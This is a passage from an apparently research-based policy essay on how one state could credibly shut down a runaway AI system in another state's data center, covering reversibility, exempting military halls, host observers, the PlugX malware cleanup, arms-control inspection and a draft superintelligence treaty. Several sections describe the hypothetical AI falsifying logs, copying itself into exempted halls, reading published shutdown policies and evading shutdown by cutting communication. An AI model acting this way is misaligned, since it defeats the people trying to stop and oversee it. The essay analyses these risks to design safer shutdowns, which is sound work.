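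If the checks confirmed A's account, the two governments could agree to erase the AI system and return everything else. Only the system would be permanently lost, and B would have consented to its erasure. A would then get most of the benefits of destruction without having to ask B to trust its account before the checks. If B refused, A would have to decide whether to leave the system in B's hands or destroy it without consent, and could no longer claim that there was no time to ask.

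### A switch that A could use again

A reversible shutdown may also frighten B because A can reverse it. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), Max Smeets, then a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, said that states might want reversibility for its "coercive value" as well as for legal reasons. OODA Loop quotes his remark that coercion is about "sticks and carrots". An attacker that can restore what it disabled has something to offer, and the victim may see the restoration as a reward.

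If only A can restore the machines, A holds something like hostages, whereas destroyed machines give it nothing to bargain with because it can't give them back. Even if A never made a demand, B's ministers might soften their position in an unrelated trade dispute while they waited for service to return. Afterwards, they would know that A could cut it off again, perhaps at a more important moment.

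Reversibility could also make A too willing to act. Rowe acknowledges that an attacker risks less with a reversible attack, though outrage, sanctions and counterattacks would still deter some attackers. A government that would never bomb a data center on weak evidence might be tempted to switch one off for a day. If A did this several times, B would have good reason to treat the next shutdown as harassment, even if it was a response to a real emergency.

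A can make its shutdown less coercive by letting B restore everything except the storage that held the AI system, and by making no demands unrelated to that system. It could also tell B how it got in, so that B could close the weakness. As with removing its own access, a saboteur would give up more by doing this than a safety-minded state would, but A would still give up something. If the same weakness existed in data centers elsewhere, A's intelligence agencies would probably want to keep it secret, and if the AI system reappeared at the site, A would need either a new way in or B's permission to shut it down again.

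## Sparing military and government workloads

Reversible disconnection may still suit a saboteur who needs State B's computers offline for only a few hours. But such a saboteur wouldn't leave the military's hall running, because a state preparing an attack would want that hall offline before almost anything else in the building. B could therefore learn more about State A's aims from this exemption than from any of A's other choices. The exemption may also be the choice most likely to let the AI system survive.

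### Why an attacker would start with these machines

Early in a crisis, each side looks for an advantage it can use in bargaining and in later fighting. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, an analysis from an American research company, predicts that each will consider attacking the other's command and control, the systems through which leaders follow events and direct their forces. It says reversible or regionally limited attacks are likely to appeal because they show a willingness to take risks while staying largely out of public view. If A cut off the military's hall for a day and then restored it, B would see almost exactly what NSI expects from an adversary preparing for war.

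The danger is greater when one system has several purposes. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton studies command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which is called entanglement. He identifies two ways a non-nuclear strike on these systems could lead to nuclear war. In the first, misinterpreted warning, the victim mistakes a strike meant to win a conventional war for preparation for a nuclear one. In the second, the damage-limitation window, the victim fears it will soon lose the systems it needs to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and escalates while it still has them.

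Acton's argument applies only partly to data centers. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) considers attacks during a conventional war, whereas A and B are at peace, and much of what a defense ministry keeps in a commercial data center has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But if the same hall runs both the army's payroll and its air-defense displays, B can't tell from an outage which one A meant to disable.

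Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory. They argue that it depends on a mistaken "use it or lose it" logic, and that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without setting off a nuclear war. If they are right, sparing the hall prevents less harm than Acton's work suggests. Sparing it would still be evidence of A's aims if a saboteur would have wanted the hall offline.

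The law of armed conflict would direct a wartime attacker to the hall that A spares. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an attacker may target only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would bring a definite military advantage. On one widely held view, an attacker able to disable the military's servers alone, perhaps by hacking them, would have to do that instead of bombing the building. A careful enemy would then cut off that one hall and leave the other nine running. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish A from an enemy by the precision of the shutdown alone, but might be able to by looking at which halls were left running.

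### What governments keep in commercial clouds

The exemption's value as evidence depends on what work the hall runs, and governments use commercial data centers very differently. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a $9 billion contract, and Amazon hosts the military's Maven Smart System, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Yet Just Security notes that US rules require contractors to store military data in the United States or on military premises, unless an official authorizes otherwise. A saboteur might lose little by sparing a foreign hall that ran only the Pentagon's less sensitive work.

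Bahrain depends on the commercial cloud much more heavily. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that Amazon's publications suggest the country has moved about 85% of its government data to the company's Bahrain data centers since 2019. In a country like that, exempting all government work might leave A with very little to shut down.

Some of the military workloads in B's data center may belong to a third country. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until 2025, when Microsoft cut off the intelligence unit responsible. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such arrangements could draw neutral countries into a war. In a shutdown, A might spare B's military workloads but still disable those of a third country,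 which would then have its own reason to suspect an attack.

Dedicated sites are much easier to spare, because A only has to leave a building or a container alone. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents and plans in a separate military data center, and Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. Amazon supplies the Pentagon with self-contained data centers that can be moved to remote locations.

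On shared machines, A would have to separate one customer's programs from another's while both used the same power, cooling and network. The Intercept (2026) calls separating civilian from military uses of the cloud extremely difficult, although governments insist on keeping classified data apart. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes a "dual-use trap" in which one data center may run both a country's hospitals and its military's targeting software. A's task is easier in the invented case because B's government has its own hall.

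### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 were the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers, according to UNIDIR. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security objects that the law requires an attacker to establish that role before attacking. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings. Amazon did not directly answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the strikes had affected US government or military work.

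Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), although AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) had reported within days of the strikes that recovery in the Emirates was making progress. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

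Governments responded mainly to Iran's wider campaign. On 11 March, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemned Iran's attacks on seven countries as a breach of international law and affirmed the right of self-defense against such attacks. It deplored the targeting of airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure", but did not mention data centers. UN News (2026) reported that thirteen members voted in favor and that China and Russia abstained.

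Bahrain's government said even less about what Iran had hit. On 1 April, its interior ministry blamed "Iranian aggression" for a fire at "a facility of a company" (Virgin Radio Dubai, 2026). Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* identifies the site as Amazon's, citing news reports. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed the central infrastructure of Amazon's data center in Bahrain, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports no confirmation on Amazon's status page.

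Six people told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI data center project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The revised plan could spread the project across the country, protect it with air defenses and put centers that hold sensitive military data in the mountains, according to Patrika's *ईरान के मिसाइल हमलों से सहम गया यूएई*, a Hindi account of the Reuters report.

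These reactions don't show how B would respond to an exemption, because Iran was already attacking both countries, used explosives, and is not known to have spared any workload on purpose. The skeptics do have some support in the Security Council's text, in which the Council condemned the attacks on each country's territory without considering what ran on the machines. If the Emirates moves its military data to separate sites, that data would be easier for a future acting state to spare but also easier for a future enemy to target.

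### How State A would know what to spare

Any outsider would struggle to learn what the buildings in the Gulf were running. RUSI points out that the largest cloud companies don't publish their client lists or the locations of their workloads, and can move work between buildings and regions almost without interruption. According to AP, Amazon doesn't usually say how many data centers it has, only that they form 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones. Even if A found the right region, it might not know which building a ministry was using that day.

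To find out which machines run military or government workloads, A could read the operator's customer records, watch network traffic or break into the machines. An enemy choosing targets would do the same. Suppose B's technicians find that A's tool contains an instruction to skip hall seven. The instruction would be the best evidence that A meant to spare the hall, but it would also show that A had spied on B to learn where its armed forces keep their computers.

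A spy would also have a reason to leave the hall running, since it can't read data on machines that are switched off. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 40% chance that A only wants to stop the AI system, a 40% chance that A is a saboteur, and a 20% chance that A is a spy using the emergency as an excuse. Suppose these three would spare the hall 90%, 10% and 95% of the time. When B sees that A has spared the hall, the probability of sabotage falls from 40% to about 7%, but the probability of espionage rises from 20% to about 32%.

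A could avoid some of this suspicion if someone else told it what to spare.

| Source of the information | What it could protect | Who learns where the workload is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list from B | Whatever B chooses | A, and anyone who steals the list | B may list too much, and workloads move |
| A digital mark from the operator | Any customer the operator can identify | Anyone who can read the mark, perhaps including the AI system | The mark shows attackers where to look |
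| The proposed Red Cross digital emblem | Medical and certain humanitarian services | Anyone who checks for the emblem | It leaves out most military and government work |

A list from B would remove A's excuse for spying, but it would also show A, a possible enemy, where B does its military computing. Listing only the halls that A may cut off would not help, because A could work out the rest by elimination. B might also be unable to write an accurate list. RUSI says most governments do not know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud infrastructure, or where that infrastructure is.

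B could instead give the list to a neutral party that would say only whether a particular machine was exempt. A could then ask about the machines the firm rented without learning much about the others. The neutral party would have to limit how many questions A asked, or A could reconstruct the list by asking about every machine in the building.

The operator could mark each workload to be spared, and the mark could follow the workload when it moved, which a written list can't do. The operator could sign the mark cryptographically so that the AI system couldn't forge it, but the system could still copy itself onto a machine that carried a genuine mark.

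The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem for a narrower purpose. In armed conflict, the red cross marks a hospital or ambulance as protected by law, and the digital version would do the same for the computers of medical services and certain humanitarian organizations. It could cover a military hospital's records but not an air-defense system or a tax office, so it would do little to show that A had spared B's military power. It would help A most in the nine commercial halls, where cutting off a hospital by mistake could lead to deaths and also defeat A's plea of necessity.

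In *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, Inverarity (2026) calls for an international legal framework to protect data centers and undersea cables. Such a framework could define a broader protective mark, but A would then have to leave more machines running, including some where the AI system might be hiding.

### The case against any exemption

A shutdown that leaves one hall running may fail to stop the AI system. Suppose a building has ten halls and the system has placed ten copies of itself there, each equally likely to be in any hall. The chance that all ten copies are outside the exempted hall is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. With five copies, it is about 41%.

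Even if A exempted only about one machine in 200, there would still be a 5% chance that at least one of ten copies survived.

A system that tries to move onto spared machines would be harder to stop. If A had published a policy of sparing military machines, the system could read it and try to enter the military's hall. If the system had five copies placed at random, the chance that at least one survives would be 41%. A 50% chance of also getting a copy into the military's hall would raise that to about 70%.

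The military's hall may also be the worst place for a copy to survive. From there, it could reach networks that matter to B's defense. If it resumed attacking A's hospitals, the attacks would come from computers serving B's armed forces, and A might mistake them for B's retaliation. A would then have to choose between leaving the copy running and cutting off the hall it had deliberately spared. On this view, A should shut down the whole building once and accept B's anger, because a failed operation would also anger B and would leave A's hospitals in danger.

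*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems and the difficulty of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. It also cautions that blocking one path to disaster does not settle the overall risk, because others may remain open. A spared hall could be one of those paths, and so could a copy in another country. If there is a 90% chance that the system is running elsewhere, and ten copies are in the building, sparing the hall raises the system's overall chance of survival only to about 97%. The exemption therefore adds the most risk when the shutdown would otherwise have worked.

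The calculation also assumes that the system can enter the military's hall as easily as any other. If the hall has its own network and tight access controls, a copy might have only a 1% chance of being there. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives then falls to about 10%. The exemption is much safer if B has already isolated its machines, so A has good reason to check before deciding what to spare, though checking may require the kind of spying that B would fear.

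A supporter of exemptions might reply that B should check and stop its own machines. B's technicians already have access to them, and B has a strong reason to remove an uncontrolled AI from its military's computers. The table shows how much a check could help if each copy were equally likely to be in any hall and none moved during the search.

| Copies in the building | Chance of survival if B doesn't check | If B finds half the copies in its hall | If B finds nine in ten |
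|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |

A thorough check would therefore remove most of the extra risk. But B would have to believe that the system existed and know what to look for. The system falsified the renting firm's logs, so it could also falsify the logs in the military's hall. A could help by giving B the signs it had used to trace the system, though this might expose A's own intelligence methods. Defense ministry technicians might also hesitate to run a detection tool supplied by the state that had just broken into their data center.

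The speed of B's check also matters, because a copy could leave the hall in the first hour of a check that takes two days. A could reduce this risk by blocking the connections between the military's hall and the other nine halls but leaving its outside link open. The military could keep working, and a copy in its hall could not easily return to the other halls. But the copy could still attack A through the outside link. A would also have to tell B about the block quickly, or B might mistake it for the start of an attack on the hall.

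A might never learn whether the check had worked, because B would be unlikely to let foreign engineers search its military's machines, and a government embarrassed by an infection there might report that it had found nothing. The reply is most convincing when B agrees to the check before the shutdown begins, much as governments chose which of their networks to include in a cleanup of the PlugX malware. Without such an agreement, A could spare the hall for a fixed period and warn that it would then cut it off unless B had checked it. This would limit the danger from a hidden copy, but it would also give B's military an ultimatum about its own computers.

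## Host observers and host control of the shutdown

State A wouldn't have to give B's military an ultimatum if B's people took part in the shutdown from the start. B could run the operation, approve each of A's steps, send observers to watch A work, or only read A's records afterward. The more of the work B controls, the less it has to guess about A's intent, because A can do less without B's agreement. But A also loses time and has to trust more people with the secret.

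### How much the host controls

The table orders the arrangements from most host control to least. The times are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Why B might believe A | Time it adds | Who in B must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| B runs the shutdown with A's information | A never touches the machines | Hours to days, while B checks the warning | Leaders, technicians and probably the data center's staff |
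| Both governments approve each step | A can't take a step that B refuses | Minutes to hours for each step | Officials who can decide, and technicians to advise them |
| B's observers watch live | B sees A's actions as they happen | Hours, unless the observers are already in place | A few observers and whoever sends them |
| B receives records afterward | B can compare A's account with its own evidence | Almost none | Nobody |

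If B runs the shutdown, it doesn't have to interpret an intrusion by A, but it still has to decide whether A's warning is honest. A hostile state could falsely report a runaway AI system to make B switch off a valuable data center, or supply a detection tool that gave it access to B's networks. B would want to check both the warning and the tool, which causes most of the delay. A would also lose control of the result, since B's government might never start the shutdown or its technicians might stop work too early.

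Joint approval limits A more directly. The two governments could set up the tool so that it accepts a command only with a digital signature from each. If the shutdown took 12 commands and B needed 20 minutes to approve each one, approval would add four hours. Approving the commands in three groups, at 20 minutes per group, would cut that to one hour. The governments would also have to decide in advance what happens if B stops answering. B's approval would mean little if A could carry on alone, but if A had to stop, the AI system could avoid shutdown by blocking communication between the governments.

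Observers who watch the shutdown live can't stop A, but they can object while there is still time to change it. They would learn most with one observer in A's control room and another in the data center, because B could then match each command with what happened to the machines.

Records are the easiest evidence for A to provide, but A could have edited them. A can reduce this doubt with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Altering the file changes the fingerprint. Before the shutdown, A would send a neutral government the fingerprint of its plan, which would not reveal the plan's contents. Afterward, A would release the plan, and B would compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one A deposited. A match would show that A had decided to spare the military's hall before anyone knew whether the hall would keep running. But A could have deposited fingerprints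 of a dozen different plans and released the plan that suited it, so the neutral government would have to confirm that it had received only one fingerprint.

Keeping a planned shutdown secret from the AI system gets harder as more people know about it. If each person had a 1% chance of letting the system find out, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with five people and about 33% with 40.

### The PlugX cleanup

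The closest working precedent for host control is an international operation in 2024 to remove PlugX, malware that lets hackers control a computer remotely. A Chinese group known as Mustang Panda had made a version that could copy itself onto USB flash drives, and it spread around the world. Each infected computer contacted a server at a fixed internet address for instructions.

In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses then contacted the server each day. Over six months, more than 2.5 million addresses from more than 170 countries contacted it.

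Sekoia could now send commands to other people's computers. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which a single reply from the server could trigger, but any infected flash drive stayed infected. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a program that could clean a flash drive if it was plugged in at the time. They considered this very intrusive because it rearranged folders on the drive and deleted files that the malware had collected.

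The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that Sekoia worried about the legal problems and left the decision to use either method to each country's police and cybersecurity agencies. An agency that wanted a cleanup would send a list of networks, and Sekoia would give it access for three months. Sekoia needed the list because a computer in one country can connect to the internet through another, so it couldn't be sure from an address alone which country a computer was in.

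French judicial authorities began the removals on 18 July 2024, working with Europol. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, Sekoia took a week to build a website where each participating country could see its infections and select the networks or address ranges to clean. The server logged every removal it attempted. The campaign mostly used the simpler self-delete command.

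Of the 34 countries that asked for data about their infections, 22 showed interest in active removal and ten carried it out. The server sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses, equal to about 6% of the number of addresses that had been contacting it on a single day. Sekoia explained that the countries asking for removal were not the most infected and that some had listed only particular networks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024).

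Host control therefore worked, but it left most of the problem unsolved. That was tolerable for old malware, but would be much less so for an AI system that could spread again from any surviving site. If the system had copies in five countries, and each country independently had an 80% chance of acting in time, the chance that all five would do so is about 33%. A can't estimate the real chances from the PlugX figures, because countries may have held back for legal or practical reasons unrelated to trust in Sekoia.

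### What the United States did under court order

The United States used the same server for its own operation to remove the PlugX malware. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says that a federal court issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and that the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

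The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, written to obtain the ninth warrant, describes the procedure. The FBI first tested the self-delete command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files or send back their contents. Working with a French police agency that had access to the server, the FBI then requested each infected computer's address and sent the command only to those in the United States. The requested warrant would last 14 days and would not allow the FBI to copy the contents of people's files. To justify another renewal, the FBI told the court that it had counted the computers receiving the command each day and that many infected computers remained.

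State B could adopt most of this. It could test A's tool on an isolated machine before allowing it near the data center, restrict it to named machines, and make A's permission expire unless B renewed it. But a test would show only what the tool did under test conditions, and a hostile state could build in a function that stayed dormant until after the test.

American officials had full control of the operation, but the owners of the computers did not know about it. The FBI asked the court to delay notice until 11 January 2025, and planned to tell owners afterward through their internet providers. If B's government secretly approved A's shutdown, the hospitals in the commercial halls could likewise be told only afterward, although they would notice the outage.

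An earlier case had a similar division of labor. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, Newman (2021) told another American court that foreign police had gained access to servers behind the Emotet malware and were working with the FBI, which wanted a warrant to search infected computers.

The PlugX cleanup was still far easier than an emergency shutdown would be. The participants had months, and PlugX didn't resist removal. The infected computers were already contacting Sekoia's server, whereas A would have to find a way in. Removal left those computers running, so no hospital lost its records. Most important for B's view of A, the countries that took part were not adversaries of the French company and police who ran the server. The cleanup shows that hosts can control a remote operation inside their own borders, but not that a host would accept such an offer from a rival.

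### Observers in arms control

Arms control provides evidence about how rivals handle observers. Under the 1975 Helsinki Accords, governments were supposed to invite foreign observers to large military exercises, but the invitations were voluntary. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* described compliance over the next decade as spotty to nonexistent.

The CSCE, a security conference of 35 states including the United States and the Soviet Union, made it compulsory to invite observers to most land exercises of at least 17,000 troops in its *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). The state where an exercise took place had to invite every other CSCE state, and each could send two observers. Their stated task was to confirm that the exercise was "non-threatening in character", which is very close to what B would want to know.

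The observers received maps and daily briefings, and could watch the main combat units. They could contact their embassies and had diplomatic immunity. But they had to follow the host's instructions, needed its approval to use their own binoculars, and had no right to see restricted sites. The host could therefore decide much of what they saw.

The Stockholm rules also let a state inspect another if it doubted that the other was complying. The receiving state had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It couldn't delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it, though its own representatives went everywhere with the inspectors. The inspection had to end within 48 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the site, and the inspecting state sent its report to all participants.

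The roles don't fit a shutdown exactly. Under the Stockholm rules, a state usually held the exercise on its own territory and could guide foreign visitors around it. In a shutdown, A conducts the operation in a building that B controls, so B's observers would need A's help to see the commands, and A's engineers would need B's help to enter the site.

Open Skies agreements are a better fit because they allow one country to fly over another and record what it sees. Under one such agreement circulated by the United Nations, the observed country places a "flight monitor" on the observing country's aircraft. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* describes the reverse arrangement in the multilateral treaty, where the observed country supplies the aircraft and the observing country puts a representative on board. In both arrangements, the side that doesn't supply the aircraft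 has someone on it. For a shutdown, this suggests placing B's technicians with the people operating A's tool.

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge" inspection of a suspected facility in another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. International inspectors may then go to the site even if the host would prefer to keep it closed. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the final report records any refusal.

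The Convention also lets the inspected state protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering sensitive equipment or logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples when the computers are logged off. In a data center, much of the evidence is on the computers, so the same precautions could leave observers with little to examine.

India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escort officers to protect a facility's confidential information and to clear up doubts that arise during an inspection. A and B would each need an escort who can do both, since each would have secrets to protect and questions to answer.

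These precedents show that distrustful governments can admit each other's observers on fixed terms, but the governments took a long time to agree on those terms. The Stockholm conference lasted from January 1984 to September 1986, and A and B couldn't negotiate anything similar in the first hours of an emergency.

### What observers could verify on site

Suppose B has two technicians in the data center and one in A's control room.

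| Question | Evidence they could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which halls lost power? | Electricity meters, circuit breakers and generator records | Whether A meant to spare the halls that stayed on |
| Which commands did A issue? | The site's own logs, compared with A's records | Commands that left no log, or that altered the logs |
| Did data leave the site? | Traffic records for outside connections, and an inventory of storage devices | The contents of encrypted traffic, and anything that left earlier |
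| Did A remove its access? | Accounts, programs and recent changes to equipment | Access that the technicians failed to find |

Power is the easiest to check. The electricity supplier has its own readings, which A would have to falsify separately from the logs inside the building. If the supplier's readings, the generators' records and the technicians' observations agree, B can be fairly sure which halls lost power and when.

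Commands are harder to verify, because A's tool and the AI system may both have been able to change the site's logs. B should copy logs from as many separate devices as it can, including network equipment that neither was known to control. Agreement among these logs is stronger evidence than a long record from one machine. Even a genuine record of a command doesn't prove that the command worked. The PlugX server's logs could show what it had sent, but not that every computer was clean. It sent about 11 payloads for each address it reached, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because flash drives had reinfected them.

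Whether observers would notice a theft depends on how much data A took and how fast. Copying a terabyte, enough for a large AI model, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and causes an obvious spike in traffic. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about nine days and could easily be mistaken for ordinary traffic. If A had been stealing data slowly for weeks before the shutdown, observers who arrived that day would need old traffic records to detect it. A list of passwords is so small that observers might never notice the transfer.

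Hidden access is the most serious gap because it would let A repeat the outage in a war. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A left hidden access behind, and B's technicians would find it half the time if it existed. If they search and find nothing, the probability falls only to 25%. If they would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 6%.

B can remove hidden access more effectively by rebuilding its systems than by searching them. Reinstalling software from clean copies and replacing every password would remove much of that access without anyone having to find it. This takes longer than reconnecting a cable, and it wouldn't remove access that A had built into the hardware's firmware. B also wouldn't learn whether A had a way into other data centers, because no observer at this one could see that.

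### Leaks, late arrivals and borrowed approval

A's intelligence agencies would object to letting a foreign technician watch them work, because they would already want to keep their way into the site secret and because B could use what the technician learned against other countries. A could show the observers only the commands that reached the machines and hide how it had gained access. But B fears that access most, so hiding it would remove much of the reassurance.

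The PlugX operation offers a little evidence about leaks. In December 2024 the FBI asked the court to keep its papers sealed, arguing that publicity could help the hackers change the malware and do further damage. But French authorities had announced their own removals in July, and the FBI still reported a steady rate of disinfection in December, so the early publicity evidently did not ruin the operation. Warning an AI system would be much more dangerous, because a running system might read about the shutdown and move, whereas the PlugX copies depended on an address that the hackers no longer controlled.

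Observers may also arrive after the shutdown is over. Even the Stockholm inspectors, whom no government could refuse within the agreed quotas, might wait 36 hours to enter. If an exercise began without advance notice to the troops, the host didn't have to invite observers unless it lasted more than 72 hours. The OSCE, which succeeded the CSCE, kept a chapter on observation in its Vienna Document of 2011. But according to the reference article *Vienna Document*, by late 2020 both Western and Russian forces were holding short-notice exercises that the document did not cover. An exception for urgent operations would similarly exempt almost every emergency shutdown from observation.

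A could shorten the wait by using people already nearby. The Stockholm rules let governments appoint diplomats stationed in the host country as observers, and B's embassy in A's capital could send someone to A's control room within an hour or two. The embassy would need a technician both governments had approved beforehand. Observers who missed the disconnection could still watch A restore service and give up its access. These steps may take days, and they matter more to B's future security than the disconnection does.

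A hostile state could exploit the delay by inviting B's observers at midnight for a shutdown at one o'clock, knowing that B could not respond in time, and later citing the invitation as proof of good faith. B should therefore give the offer little weight unless B could realistically have accepted it.

Even if B could accept an invitation to send observers, its ministers might fear that A only wanted their approval. A photograph of B's officials in A's control room would suggest to the public that B had agreed to the shutdown, and A's lawyers might argue that the officials' presence amounted to consent. B could send its officials with a written statement that they were there to watch and had no authority to approve anything. The statement would do more to counter the legal argument than to correct the public's impression.

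B's observers should also be free to publish their findings without A's permission, including a finding that the shutdown was unnecessary. A saboteur would have more to lose from such a report than a state that had told the truth. Other countries might still doubt the report, since B's government could edit it before publication. An observer from a third country could give them a separate account, but A and B would have to trust one more person with the secret.

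## Public statements of aims and end dates

State A can very easily publish a promise of limited aims, but so could a saboteur. The promise becomes more useful if A commits beforehand to which machines it will disconnect and when it will stop, because State B and its observers can then compare A's conduct with what it promised.

The most detailed proposal for such a statement comes from a draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025; published in conference proceedings in July 2026) contains the draft. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training above a set amount of computation. Article XII would let members take "Protective Actions" against anyone who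 broke the limits, including states that had never joined.

### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every member, and bases the right to stop it on self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Under paragraph 2, a state needs credible evidence before acting that someone is breaking the limits or is about to. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and except in urgent cases the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

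State A would have trouble meeting these conditions. The AI system in B's data center is attacking hospitals, but it may be far from superintelligent, and the firm that rents the machines may never have trained a model. Article XII is about people who deliberately build something dangerous, whereas A faces a system that nobody controls. A could still borrow the article's rules on announcing and ending an operation.

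Paragraph 3 permits much more than disconnection, including seizing chips and destroying them by military force. Under paragraph 4, states are to minimize harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Article XII contains no exemption for military workloads, although the treaty would allow less intrusive monitoring of military data centers in ordinary times. Paragraph 5 forbids using an operation as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. The operation must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone.

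Paragraph 6 requires a public statement when the operation begins, or "as soon as security permits". In it, the acting state must:

- explain the protective purpose;
- identify the AI activities and assets it is targeting;
- give the conditions for stopping;
- commit to stopping once those conditions are met.

State A might announce that it had disconnected the 400 machines the firm rents because an AI system on them was attacking hospitals, and that it would end the operation once technicians confirmed the system was gone. It wouldn't have to give an end date or admit host observers. It could also decide for itself when security permitted an announcement, so State B might hear nothing in the hours when it most needed an explanation.

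Under paragraph 7, the operation must end without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, if someone verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant hardware, or if the acting state decides that the threat has abated. Certification would protect B best because it could end the operation against A's wishes. But while inspectors can monitor the chips to confirm that a training project has stopped, they would find it much harder to certify that no copy of a runaway system had survived.

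In paragraph 8, members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative and not to retaliate. This promise could help A more than anything in A's own statement, because B would have agreed in advance on what counts as a legitimate operation. But B could argue that A's operation wasn't measured, or that A had broken one of the other requirements. If B had never joined the treaty, it would have made no such promise, even though Article XII purports to authorize action against it.

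Paragraph 9 provides for a later review by the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so if either acted against the other, it would help judge its own operation. The Council could respond to a violation by adding monitoring, imposing sanctions, demanding that hardware be given up, or recommending Protective Actions. The listed remedies don't include compensation for the host. Another version of the text, *Article XII*, would also have the Council report to a conference of all members, which would give a smaller host a wider audience for its complaint.

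The review might also come too late. A member accused of misusing Article XII would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If B complained at the start of a three-day shutdown, the explanation might arrive two days after the shutdown ended.

Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties often leave such powers implicit. Their draft makes the powers explicit to deter states from building superintelligence, and because a detailed text can include safeguards against misuse. The draft would require each operation to end, but would set no end date for the permission to act. The treaty would have unlimited duration, and a state that withdrew would remain subject to Article XII.

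### What gives a promise weight

Naming the targets gives B a claim it can check. If A says only that it is acting against a dangerous AI system, almost any pattern of damage would be consistent with that statement. But if A lists 400 machines and promises to disable nothing else, B can show that A broke its promise by finding one more machine that A disabled.

The list has to exist before anyone surveys the damage. If publishing it early would warn the AI system, A could deposit a fingerprint of the list with a neutral government, as with the shutdown plan. A should also promise to report its mistakes, because B may otherwise take one wrongly disconnected machine as proof that the whole statement was false.

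Breaking a promise to leave must also carry a penalty. A's public may not punish its leaders for staying too long, because voters whose hospitals are under attack may want them to stay. A would therefore do better to give someone else the means to punish it for breaking the promise.

For example, A could place $1 billion with a third country, which would pay it to B if A kept secret access to the site after the deadline. Suppose that access is worth $500 million to a hostile A. If B has a 30% chance of discovering it, A's expected loss is $300 million, so A still gains by keeping the access. If B has a 60% chance, the expected loss is $600 million, and A does better to give the access up. A large deposit therefore achieves little if B can't detect a violation. The governments would also have to arrange the deposit before an emergency, and a very hostile A might value the access more than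 any deposit it would offer.

Automatic expiry relies less on punishment. A could operate through an account that stops working at a stated time unless B extends it. B's technicians could inspect this arrangement during the shutdown, and A would have to do something new and visible to keep using the account after that time. But the expiry wouldn't cover hidden access, so A could appear to keep its word by letting the announced account lapse while keeping another way in.

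### A fixed date or a cessation condition

How an operation should end has received less attention than how it should begin, and the same is true of agreements to limit AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to decide when to loosen or end such an agreement. Finke judges each by how accurately it tracks the real danger, how well it can be verified, how far it respects national sovereignty, and how much precedent it has in earlier treaties.

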